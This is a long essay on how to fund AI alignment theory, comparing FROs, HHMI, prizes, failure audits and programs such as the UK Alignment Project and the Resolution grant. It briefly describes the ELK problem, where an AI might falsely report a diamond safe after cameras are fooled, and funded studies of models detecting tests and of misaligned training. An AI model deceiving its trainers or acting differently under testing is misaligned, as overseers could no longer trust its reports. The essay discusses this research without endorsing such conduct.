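But funders can supervise a change of method more easily than a change of aim. E11 Bio, one of Convergent's FROs, wants to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. Even if it replaces its whole method, its funders can still check what a map costs. If a theory team's North Star is to understand goals, its funders have no such figure to check, and C's author could adopt the same North Star. The funders would be relying on the team's judgment about what counts as progress, much as they would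 if they gave A's author a salary and no instructions.

Mistakes would cost far more, though. With $30 million, the invented agency could give all fifty applicants, As and Cs alike, the maximum EAGER grant and have $10 million left. Giving the whole sum to one team makes sense only if its members gain a lot from working together, or if the funder is much better at judging teams than proposals.

A portfolio team would also need a different contract from the one NSF offers. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress proposed a version of X-Labs that included one kind of award for projects like FROs and another that would give institutions a block grant. NSF's program is much closer to the first.

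A's author might still find Phase 0 attractive. It pays nearly four times as much as the largest EAGER grant, and nine months is long enough to find out whether a definition includes the brick. But the team must also produce plans for governance, intellectual property, data and research security, along with three alternative budgets for Phase 1. A theorist who needs only two colleagues and a whiteboard would have little use for most of these. And if the definition failed, an honest team would recommend against proceeding, so the useful part of its work would lead to a refusal.

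### Do FROs work?

Supporters can point to products that other people can use, as the FROs promised. Besides Lean and the proteomics methods, the Federation of American Scientists lists the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets in the body, and a global atlas for a method of removing carbon dioxide by making seawater more alkaline.

Much less is known about failures. Leaders of FROs accept that not every FRO will succeed, according to UIDP, a group that connects universities with companies. Marblestone and Gamick describe founders who struggled to make quick decisions, manage growing teams or release a product before it felt perfect. They also say that raising more money midway is difficult. But they name no FRO that closed without producing its tool, and the first FROs are only now reaching the end of their planned terms. Without a list of failures, nobody can calculate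 a success rate or learn which projects were a bad fit.

There is no controlled evidence either, because researchers have not compared FROs with similar university projects. Such a comparison would be hard to make, since Convergent deliberately picks projects that it believes nobody else would take on. It may well be right about that, but the published results don't show whether a university would have needed ten more years to produce the drug map, or whether three laboratories could have produced most of it between them for half the price.

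People who like independent labs may still doubt that the government should pay for them. Pierre Azoulay, who found with Greenblatt that risky NIH grants were less likely to be renewed, has written skeptically in *Science* about scaling up such labs with public money. Other critics worry about accountability. Some also fear that X-Labs will take funds from university grants, to which the Federation of American Scientists answers that the program uses its own directorate's budget and accounts for only about 2 percent of NSF's research spending.

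NSF could learn from X-Labs if it planned now to follow the teams it turns away after Phase 0. Tracking them for several years would show whether they found other money and built their tools anyway. The comparison with funded teams would be better if NSF chose by lottery among teams that its reviewers rated equally. However, the first topic has only seven teams, so the sample would be tiny, and all of them would be building instruments. Testing this kind of organization on theory would require teams that start without a deliverable, and NSF's current rules exclude such teams.

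## Judging people and past results instead of plans

Panels, exams and deliverables require an applicant to describe a result before finding it. An agency can avoid this by choosing a researcher and letting them decide what to work on, or by waiting for finished work and paying for the best of it.

### Long appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and by 1984 had strong evidence that the method worked. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007, but he said he would have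 lost his funding if the evidence had come too late for the renewal.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) because they suspect that few scientists would take the same risk. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private nonprofit that reduces the risk. HHMI appoints biologists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. Anyone it drops gets two more years of funding. Manso had argued in an earlier theoretical paper that people explore most when early failure does them little harm and later success is well rewarded, and HHMI seems to work this way. About 15 percent of the investigators in the study lost their appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second. The number of papers they had published affected only the second decision.

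The study followed 73 biologists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995. HHMI had no list of runners-up, so Azoulay and colleagues built a comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH for further money. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, degree, type of laboratory and career age. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators, and dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

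HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than expected from the comparison group's output, and 97 percent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent. The two groups did about equally well for the first three years after the appointments. The gap appeared only in the fourth or fifth year, so a funder that checked after a two-year grant would have seen no benefit.

The HHMI investigators also produced about 35 percent more "flops", papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had published before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier work, since picking rising stars should not by itself have led to more failures. However, scientists who publish more will have more flops even if they take no extra risks. In the study's weighted comparisons, total output rose by about 26 percent and flops by 31 to 37 percent, so flops can't have grown much as a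 share of papers. HHMI investigators also changed topics more than the comparison group did, which is better evidence of exploration.

The study's design can't rule out that HHMI's jury was good at spotting people who were about to do their best work anyway. It also can't separate the effect of freedom from that of money, since HHMI investigators had generous budgets. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers. Talented students may also have sought out their laboratories.

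Nintil, a blog on science and its funding, adds that HHMI investigators already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the comparison group before their appointments, a gap that seems hard to remove by weighting. It also points out that fewer than a tenth of NIH's standard grants now last three years or less, so the contrast with HHMI is smaller than the study implies. Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience* reports that metascience researchers generally agree that the study should not change anyone's mind. That seems a little harsh. The study is fair evidence that long, lenient funding suits scientists who have already done excellent work, though the 97 percent figure is probably too high.

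### People without a record

HHMI's jury looked for a "big hit", an influential paper that the nominee had published without their former supervisor. Few people in alignment theory could show one, and theorists from a rival school might not accept it. Reviewers who judge people would therefore still disagree about standards, but over the CV instead of the proposal. A's author, who might have just left physics, would have no hits in alignment. NIH panels already penalize newcomers more heavily for risk, and a funder that looked only at records would shut them out completely.

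Researchers' records do carry some information. When the European Research Council (2018) had experts grade 223 completed projects, they found a scientific breakthrough in 27 percent of those by established researchers and 12 percent of those by researchers starting out. But an agency that funded only established researchers for this reason would have nobody to fund in a field where everyone is starting out.

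A funder can also get to know people personally. Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences program at the Rockefeller Foundation for over 20 years, told new staff to visit candidates in their laboratories and talk with them "sitting on stools and smoking". He wanted them to build a circle of hardheaded scientists whose private opinions they could trust, because people exaggerate in written references. This could help A for the same reason as a talk with an EAGER officer. But in a field as small as alignment theory, the funder's circle may consist of people from one school of thought and their friends.

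Other schemes are meant to make risk bearable for people without secure jobs. In *A Vision of Metascience*, Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu (2022) suggest fellowships for established scientists who want to change fields, which would let A's author use a record in physics. They also suggest insuring young academics against failing to get tenure. If 80 percent get it, a premium of $8,000 a year for six years could pay more than $300,000 to each one who doesn't. (Without interest the sum is $240,000, so the premiums would have to earn a good return to reach the larger figure.) The insurance would protect A's author if the work on a definition failed, but it would pay C's author just as much.

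Longer support also makes false awards more expensive. Suppose a theorist costs $150,000 a year, an invented figure. A false award to C's author would waste $300,000 over two years. On HHMI's terms, with five years of support and two more if renewal is refused, it would waste $1.05 million. HHMI's first review can be lenient because its second is strict, and the second can be strict because biologists roughly agree on what an important paper looks like. But alignment theorists may still disagree about C after five years.

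An agency might therefore prefer to fund many people briefly and drop those who show little promise. Nintil describes a mathematical model in which this strategy produces the most breakthroughs, but objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Researchers who expect to lose their funding after a year will propose work that shows promise within a year.

### Why proposals and finished work reward different questions

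Judging finished work instead of plans changes what researchers attempt, even if the same people do the judging. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) explain this in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* with a model of what scientists expect to learn.

They assume that an experiment is valuable when it changes people's beliefs. To estimate that value in advance, someone lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by the change in belief it would cause, and adds the products. The estimate depends on who supplies the probabilities and whose beliefs are supposed to change.

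Suppose reviewers give a claim a probability *r*, and a conclusive experiment can settle it. Under the scoring rule that Gross and Bergstrom use in their main example, the reviewers learn (1 − *r*)² if the claim proves true and *r*² if it proves false. Reviewers reading a proposal use their own probabilities, so they expect to learn

*r*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)*r*² = *r*(1 − *r*),

which is highest when *r* is one half. The applicant gives the claim a different probability, *p*, and expects the reviewers to learn

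*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

Here are the results for an applicant who is 90 percent sure of two claims:

| | Claim that reviewers think has an even chance | Claim that reviewers give a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers expect to learn | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| What the applicant expects them to learn | 0.25 | 0.73 |

A grant applicant should propose to test a claim that reviewers think is about as likely to be true as false. Testing a claim that the applicant believes but most reviewers doubt is a better way to produce a striking paper, because a positive result would surprise them. A grant panel has no reason to credit the applicant's private confidence, whereas reviewers of a finished paper can see the result.

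This has a limit when experiments are inconclusive. If nearly everyone is certain a claim is false, they will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke, so even a confident researcher does better to choose a question people can still change their minds about.

Reviewers of proposals can also disagree among themselves. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a field in which 70 percent of researchers are convinced there is no life on Mars and 30 percent are equally convinced there is. An experiment that could settle the matter is worth 1 to anyone it proves wrong. Reviewers who consider only their own learning value it at 0, because each expects to be proved right. If they consider what the whole field would learn, those who doubt life on Mars value it at 0.3 and the others at 0.7, for an average of 0.42. So an agency that wants to settle disputes between schools of thought should tell reviewers to consider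 what other people would learn. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that a panel discussion helps, because it shows reviewers where their colleagues disagree.

### What the model assumes

The result depends on reviewers valuing changes in belief, using their own probabilities, and agreeing on how to interpret the evidence. It doesn't require them to be timid or biased. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that agreement on how to interpret evidence might be called "the scientific paradigm". They compare questions of equal importance and leave out competition for limited grants. They don't claim that either kind of review is better for science.

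Judging finished work loses much of its advantage when reviewers don't agree on how to read evidence. Suppose A's author shows that small models which meet the definition keep steering toward the same outcome in new surroundings. A theorist who thinks goals are only a way of describing systems may say this result was equally likely whether or not the definition is right, and so won't change their beliefs even if the result surprises others. A proof that a popular definition also applies to bricks would do better, because every school can check it and most would have to respond.

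The model also has a fixed list of competing claims, one of which is true. Some of the best theory adds a claim that was not on anyone's list. Reviewers may recognize its value once they have used it, but the equations don't measure this kind of learning.

A researcher in the model is also confident of being right, so a project that looks risky to others looks fairly safe to her. Being paid for results is less attractive to a researcher who knows her work will probably fail. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* argues that rewards that make scientists work hard also discourage them from taking risks. Outsiders can't observe risk or effort, so a failed project earns nothing whether the scientist was unlucky or idle.

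### What a prize for theory needs

A prize pays only for finished work, so researchers need another source of support while they do it. Prizes therefore suit people with salaries or savings, and questions that take weeks rather than years.

The funder also needs either a problem stated so exactly that anyone can recognize a solution, or a jury that entrants trust. Nielsen and Qiu propose funding prizes for extremely unlikely discoveries by taking out insurance against them. One example is a proof that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). The less likely the discovery, the larger the prize that a small premium can buy. These prizes don't need a jury capable of subtle judgment. However, AI has made the odds much harder to estimate, and the winner might be whoever has access to the best model.

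*The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares research funded by three Spinoza prizes with research funded by five large project grants. A jury awards the Spinoza prize to Dutch scientists for earlier work, and they spend the money on new research. The projects funded by grants included risky parts, but these could fail without endangering the rest. Interviewees described this as a way to get through peer review. Eight cases can't establish much about funding in general, but they show how a proposal can look daring while its main results are safe.

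### The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does alignment theory, ran a prize contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's fictional Alice gave up on. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, explains the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates traps to stop robbers, and its trainers want it to report truthfully whether the diamond is still there. But a robber might fool the cameras, and trainers who rely on them could then reward the AI for a false report.

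The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave entrants a way to tell failure from success without running an experiment. An entrant proposed a training method, and ARC tried to describe a case in which a system trained that way would give clearly wrong answers to simple questions even though it had the information to answer correctly. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC had found such a case for every method it had thought of so far. ARC was interested in the worst case, so a counterexample counted even if it might never come up in practice.

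Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in prizes to eight of the 25 people who had entered by mid-January. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That is less than the old $300,000 limit on a single EAGER grant, and it bought many separate attempts at one problem. But more than two-thirds of the proposals earned nothing, and a typical prize would not have supported a researcher for long.

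The contest had a stated problem and also needed a jury, because ARC was rewarding promising ideas and not only complete solutions. Entrants had to trust its opinion of what was promising. They also built on one another's ideas, which made credit hard to divide. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one person who had received a retroactive prize estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money. (The half of the credit that depended on both of them was to be split equally.)

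The problem remained open after the contest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, roughly the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC called this an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. The contest had asked for training methods, so ARC's own research had moved to a question that entrants were not asked to answer. This is a common risk with prizes in a young field, because the funder has to state a problem before anyone knows which problem matters.

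Proposal C could not have won, because it offers a unifying framework for agency, not a training method. Proposal A could not have won either. But a funding agency could run a similar contest for definitions of a goal, in which anyone could submit a definition or win money by finding a counterexample to one. The brick example would eliminate many entries immediately. Paying for counterexamples would also reward people like Alice, who learn why a problem is hard without solving it.

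### A funder that claims to take risks should have failures

Nielsen and Qiu suggest judging funders by past results too. In their "failure audit", independent auditors would check what became of a program's grants, and the program's manager would lose their job if fewer than, say, half had failed. The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* similarly argues that a true high-risk program should require most of its investments to fail.

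Nielsen and Qiu give the example of the European Research Council's 2018 report. They call it self-congratulatory because it says that the agency mostly funds high-risk work and that 79 percent of projects led to a breakthrough or a major advance. They don't recognize a definition of "high risk" under which almost every project succeeds.

Evaluators rated 19 percent of a random sample of 223 completed European Research Council (ERC) projects as breakthroughs, 60 percent as major advances, 20 percent as incremental and 1 percent as having no appreciable scientific contribution. The share in the top two grades was between 71 and 81 percent in every such evaluation from 2015 to 2020, according to the ERC's *Qualitative evaluation of completed ERC projects*.

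Nielsen and Qiu leave out that the European Research Council raised the same worry itself. In the conclusion of its report, the council wrote that the small number of low grades could have indicated a reluctance to take enough risk. Its answer, elsewhere in the report, is a weaker claim than the one Nielsen and Qiu attack. It argued that many of the incremental projects had been high-risk, so the panels must have taken a moderate amount of risk.

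The claim about risk is also less solid than it looks. The report says only 10 percent of projects were not high-risk/high-gain, but evaluators could answer "neutral", and the report doesn't explain how those answers were counted. Evaluators also judged the risk about seven years after the award, when they knew the results, and a project that had produced a breakthrough would naturally look high-gain. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim* reports that the agency penalized applicants with a record of highly novel work, which is better evidence.

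Nielsen and Qiu are probably right to be suspicious, but a quota of failures would be a poor remedy for alignment theory. Suppose the invented agency has funded three As and four Cs, and half of the As fail. An auditor who saw that the Cs were empty would count 5.5 failures out of seven, or 79 percent, and the manager would easily meet the quota. An auditor who trusted the final reports would count every C as a success and find a failure rate of 21 percent, the same as the European Research Council's. If the manager had funded only Cs, the first auditor would find a failure rate of 100 percent, which would also meet the quota.

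Managers of small programs could also be fired unfairly, by chance. If each of seven grants has a 50 percent chance of failing, there is an even chance that three or fewer will fail, and the manager would be fired for having too few failures.

### Counting failure for proposal A

An audit of theory grants would have to record how each project failed. A's author has said in advance what would sink the definition, so theorists from other schools could later place the project in one of four groups:

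1. The definition met its conditions.
2. It failed one of them, and the author explained why in a way that others can use.
3. It failed, or the author gave up, and nobody learned much.
4. No possible result would have counted as failure.

Projects in the second group are the best sign that an agency takes risks sensibly. A large third group suggests the agency is choosing weak researchers or not asking them to write up what went wrong. The fourth group consists of Cs, which an auditor should count as false awards rather than brave failures.

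The agency would have to require and publish these accounts. Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser, who study failure in science, note that failed work often goes unpublished and leaves few traces for outsiders. An auditor who came too early could also put a researcher in the wrong group. James Rothman, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013, said in an interview quoted by the Good Science Project that he had five years of failure before the first sign of success.

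A failure audit covers only the proposals an agency funded. For those it rejected, Nielsen and Qiu recommend an "anti-portfolio", a public list of missed opportunities. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm that turned down Apple and Google, keeps such a list. A science agency could follow its rejected applicants for ten years and publish the cases where they succeeded without its money.

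## How alignment theory has been funded so far

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened a grant competition called the Alignment Project. Theorists and experimenters applied for the same money under the same criteria, so it is the best real example of how a public funder treats a proposal like A. (ARIA's Safeguarded AI also paid theorists, but only for work that fitted its director's plan.)

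### Eight hundred applications and sixty grants

The Institute started with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public funders, several philanthropies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Winners could also get computing time, for which Amazon had offered £5 million in credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

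More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, or about 7.5 percent of the applications. If the £27 million all went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000, or about $600,000, compared with NSF's current limit of $400,000 for an EAGER grant.

The first round was planned as follows:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest by September 10, with their relevant publications and a rough budget.
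2. Researchers at the Institute, called Research Sponsors, judged these against five criteria. Applicants were to hear by September 18.
3. Each shortlisted applicant spent about three weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions.

The Alignment Project's criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver, and applicants did not have to offer a benchmark. In its answers for applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI wrote that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies and that a research paper was an acceptable result.

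### Proposals A and C apply

A should do well on relevance, because one of the fund's two main questions was how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and a theory of goals bears directly on what a system will attempt. It should also meet the innovation criterion. On feasibility, A can describe a year's work and the two ways it could fail.

The other two criteria are harder to meet. "Actionability" meant clear, tangible outputs relevant to real-world needs, but a definition is useful mainly to other theorists until somebody builds a test based on it. On capacity, UK AISI told people changing careers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. The physicist who wrote A has only just changed fields and has no such evidence.

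A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so one weak answer could be enough to reject it. If A had a 90 percent chance of passing each of the first three and a 50 percent chance of passing each of the last two (invented figures), it would pass all five only 18 percent of the time. C might do better if it promised a workshop for regulators and included a long list of publications. But the Institute told applicants that it judged expressions of interest "holistically", so it may have applied the rule less strictly in practice.

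C should do badly in the weeks with a Research Sponsor, for the same reason it would in a conversation with an EAGER officer. But the Institute kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". This stops a sponsor from pushing a favorite through, but it also means that the person who has questioned C's author most closely has no vote. A conscientious sponsor will also have helped C's author write a better application.

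The Institute pays winners monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. If a team can't complete its project and has no valid reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. A proof that every version of A's definition includes the brick ought to count as a valid reason, but A's author would be wise to agree on that with the funders before signing.

### How much went to theory?

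The Institute grouped its research priorities by academic discipline, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography first, followed by computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory, with interpretability and benchmark design further down. The Institute deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated.

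Organizing the call this way partly makes up for the lack of a paradigm, because each discipline brings its own standards. A complexity theorist who has never thought about alignment can still check whether a theorem is correct and whether it was hard to prove, but may be less able to judge whether it helps with alignment. A's author would have to present the definition as economics or learning theory, or rely on the Institute's openness to questions outside its list.

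Six of the sixty awards give some idea of the range. The Institute describes three of them, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes the sixth.

| Project | What the researchers plan to do | Is there an obvious test of success? |
|---|---|---|
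| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Build an AI system that tracks how trustworthy its sources are and has one component check another's hypotheses | Yes, once the system exists |
| Mechanism and information design (Yale and MIT) | Model how an AI system adapts to its users, and how its designers could use memory and forgetting to shape its behavior | No |
| Precision optimisation (Stanford) | Test a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution | Yes |
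| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Stanford) | Model how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system | No |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Stanford) | Find out what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Partly |
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | Study models' ability to detect that someone is testing them | Yes |

By this count, two of the six projects are theory without a benchmark. If the same share held for all sixty, about 20 projects would be of this kind, and they would have received about £9 million. This estimate is very rough, because a funder or a university chose to publicize these six projects, so they are not a random sample. The true figure could easily be half or double.

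The misalignment model closely resembles proposal A. It is meant to describe in general terms how training goes wrong, and another theorist could reject its assumptions. So a public funder will pay for this kind of work. But its author, Ben Van Roy, is a Stanford professor, and the economists behind the other theory project, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, hold named chairs at Yale and MIT. Their standing in neighboring fields may have reassured reviewers, as a benchmark would have for proposal B. A newcomer's proposal would be a tougher test of whether public funders will support such work.

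When it announced the sixty winners, the Institute promised to open another round in the summer. Applications are now closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar program in 2026 "unlikely" without giving a reason, though the Institute expects to run other academic grant programs.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in the United States

NSF had tried something similar two years earlier, in partnership with the philanthropic organizations Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million.

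The program covered alignment in principle. NSF's examples of unsafe behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment theorists worry about. But every proposal had to contain four labeled sections:

- *Components* described the learning parts of the system and why they suited it.
- *Rationale* explained in plain language what safety meant for the whole system, and why it was critical.
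- *Safety Plan* gave the conditions under which the system would be safe, and a technique for establishing how far it was.
- *Validation* showed how the team would test that technique through simulation, prototypes and actual learning systems.

NSF returned a proposal without review if any section was missing. For larger projects, the validation plan also had to include an experiment on an actual learning system.

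A's author has no system to make safe and no guarantee to validate. The prediction about small models could fill part of the last section, but the author would have to invent the rest. The proposal would then be about the safety of some system, and defining a goal would be only a preliminary step. C would need the same changes, and having to state precisely what safety means would probably reveal its weaknesses. Even B would need some work, because NSF warned that testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives only limited assurance.

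These requirements were reasonable for a program about safe systems. NSF was willing to accept mathematical proof as evidence, but it wanted theory that ended in a guarantee about something an engineer could build. That rules out work on what should be guaranteed.

NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round, to 11 projects according to ExecutiveGov. Several involved reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. A second deadline followed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the program.

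It is less clear what the US government funds now. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of superintelligence research, which could mean almost any work on advanced AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a center for superintelligence standards called CAISSI. Its latest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about evaluation, and NIST's *Super intelligence* page lists the agency's work in this area as research, testing, guidelines and standards. None of this points to a grant program for alignment theory at either agency, although A's author could apply to NSF's ordinary computer science programs.

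The government also has few people working on AI safety. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the federal division that assesses new AI products is tiny, has no permanent leader, and no longer publishes its research.

### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

Philanthropies have funded alignment longer than governments have. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calls Open Philanthropy the largest philanthropic funder in the area and estimates that it gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The Alignment Project's first £15 million was therefore a large addition.

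In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety. It planned to spend $40 million and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy also published a guide that listed about a hundred example projects and explained what it wanted to see in proposals for each area.

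Its staff marked eight areas as favorites. Most involved experiments on language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, or planting hidden faults and testing whether standard methods remove them. The most theoretical favorite was estimating the probability of misbehavior too rare to find by sampling.

Open Philanthropy set a "high bar" for two areas, one of which was conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. It may have done so because, as it wrote, reasoning well about these risks is extremely challenging. If a funder finds a kind of work hard to do and hard to judge, asking for more convincing proposals will lead it to fund fewer bad ones, but also to reject some good ones.

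The call had other options for A. Open Philanthropy wanted studies of why trained models generalize well or badly, new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems, and experiments on whether language models have goals that persist across different inputs. A could supply the missing definition for such an experiment, but an experimenter could apply without one by proposing to measure whether a model makes consistent choices. This made an experimental version of A's question easier to propose than A itself.

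### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In 2026 Coefficient Giving funded theory on a much larger scale, with a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit. The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

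Neither condition requires a research result, unlike the milestones at DARPA or in NSF's X-Labs. This suits theory, since nobody has to predict a theorem two years ahead. But successful hiring is weak evidence that the research is good, particularly because Resolution says it pays well above normal university and nonprofit salaries. Coefficient Giving has mainly bet on the founders' judgment.

Coefficient Giving's speed is impressive, though public competitions don't have to be very slow. The Alignment Project planned to decide on hundreds of applicants within eight to ten weeks of the first deadline. Coefficient Giving had to consider only one organization, whose leaders already had long records in the field.

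Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, working on several lines of theory and experiment, including learning theory, game theory, and oversight of AI systems more capable than their overseers. The founders list agent foundations under game theory, so A's author would at least have colleagues there. They admit that every line of research could fail, but hope that success in any one would make people more confident that an AI system is safe before they train it.

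Spreading the money over many ideas doesn't by itself justify putting them all in one organization. If five lines of research each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent, whether one nonprofit pursues all five or five nonprofits pursue one each.

The founders' better argument is that partial successes can fill one another's gaps. Learning theory might show when in training an intervention has the most effect, while oversight research shows what behavior to encourage. Suppose each line of research also has a 20 percent chance of partial success, and any two partial successes add up to a full one. The chance of overall success then rises from 41 to 59 percent. These figures are invented, and it is generous to assume that any two partial results would fit together. Separate groups could also combine their results, but the founders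 think they would do so too slowly. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have only a few chances to respond to one another's work.

Their other reasons are practical. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with groups that have weak security, and a large organization can spread the cost of good security over many projects. A single organization can also more easily raise money for the enormous amount of computing that automated research needs.

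The main danger is that the lines of research will stop being independent. Resolution's research directors will have considerable freedom over what they study and whom they hire, but they all report to Geoffrey Irving, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far. If Irving and Coefficient Giving share a mistaken idea of what progress looks like, all the lines could suffer. The founders also expect to compete with other groups for a small number of experienced researchers, and don't plan to train people who still need much mentoring. Resolution will have a small budget for grants to outsiders, which could help a few of them.

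### The people who can judge this work

Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Two other Resolution founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the Institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. Other members of the team are joining them.

The Institute's ability to judge theory probably depended heavily on that team. Outside experts took part only after the Research Sponsors had cut more than 800 applications to 101, so about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections happened at the first stage. The timetable allowed eight days for that stage, or about a hundred applications a day. At that pace, a reader has to recognize a good idea almost at once. Someone who had spent years on alignment might do that with A, but a civil servant with a list of criteria would be more likely to look at the publications.

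There is no direct evidence that these departures led to the Institute's decision not to repeat the program this year. The Institute has more than 100 technical staff, so it may be able to rebuild. It also has sixty new grant holders, many of whom came to alignment from established sciences and could review future applications.

A government that wants to fund alignment theory has to compete for reviewers with the organizations it might fund. Resolution can offer good pay, colleagues and a chance to do the research, while a job in a grants office is mostly reviewing proposals. The public can still benefit from the work of people who have joined Resolution, since it intends to publish openly by default. But these people now help a private organization choose its research, and an outsider with an unusual idea has to persuade Resolution or find another funder.

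NSF has less to lose because it relies on outside reviewers and regularly borrows academics as program officers. For the same reason, it never had to build a team that knew alignment well.

### When AI companies help pay

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed. These companies can supply more money and computing than a small public fund could, and they have an interest in safer systems. They also have an interest in which problems are seen as serious, so a company might prefer research that improves its next model to research into whether anyone should build it.

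OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. However, the Institute had left some room for influence by telling applicants in 2025, before OpenAI joined, that certain funders might apply their own additional scoring methods. That is harmless if a foundation wants to support economists, but it would be more worrying if a company could score a proposal to look for faults in its own models.

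Sponsors can influence which projects are funded without having a vote. Applicants can see who is paying and may avoid proposing projects that would embarrass a sponsor. The Institute also advertises its priority access to the companies' best models, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with them. None of the six awards in the table looks like a favor to a company, but the table can't include projects that applicants avoided proposing.

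NSF gave its partners a smaller role in 2023. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review process and read proposals, panel summaries and unsigned reviews, but NSF made the decisions. Their employees could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. A public agency could apply the same rules to AI companies, though a company that contributes millions may want more say. An outside body could also manage the money. Leading AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, and the independent Meridian Institute initially ran it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

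Advisers can have conflicts of interest as well. Yoshua Bengio, an adviser to the Alignment Project, founded LawZero, which won funding from it. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, sat on OpenAI's board when the project began. These ties don't show that anyone judged their own application, because the advisers' stated job was to guide the fund's direction and the Institute said it would consider conflicts from the first stage. As with golden tickets, stricter conflict rules could exclude the people who best understand the proposals.

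Resolution's founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak out loudly if they found alignment too hard. They have no company money for now, but they expect a wave of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock-market listing. A donor whose wealth is in AI stock has some of the same interests as the company, although many such donors may care far more about avoiding a disaster.

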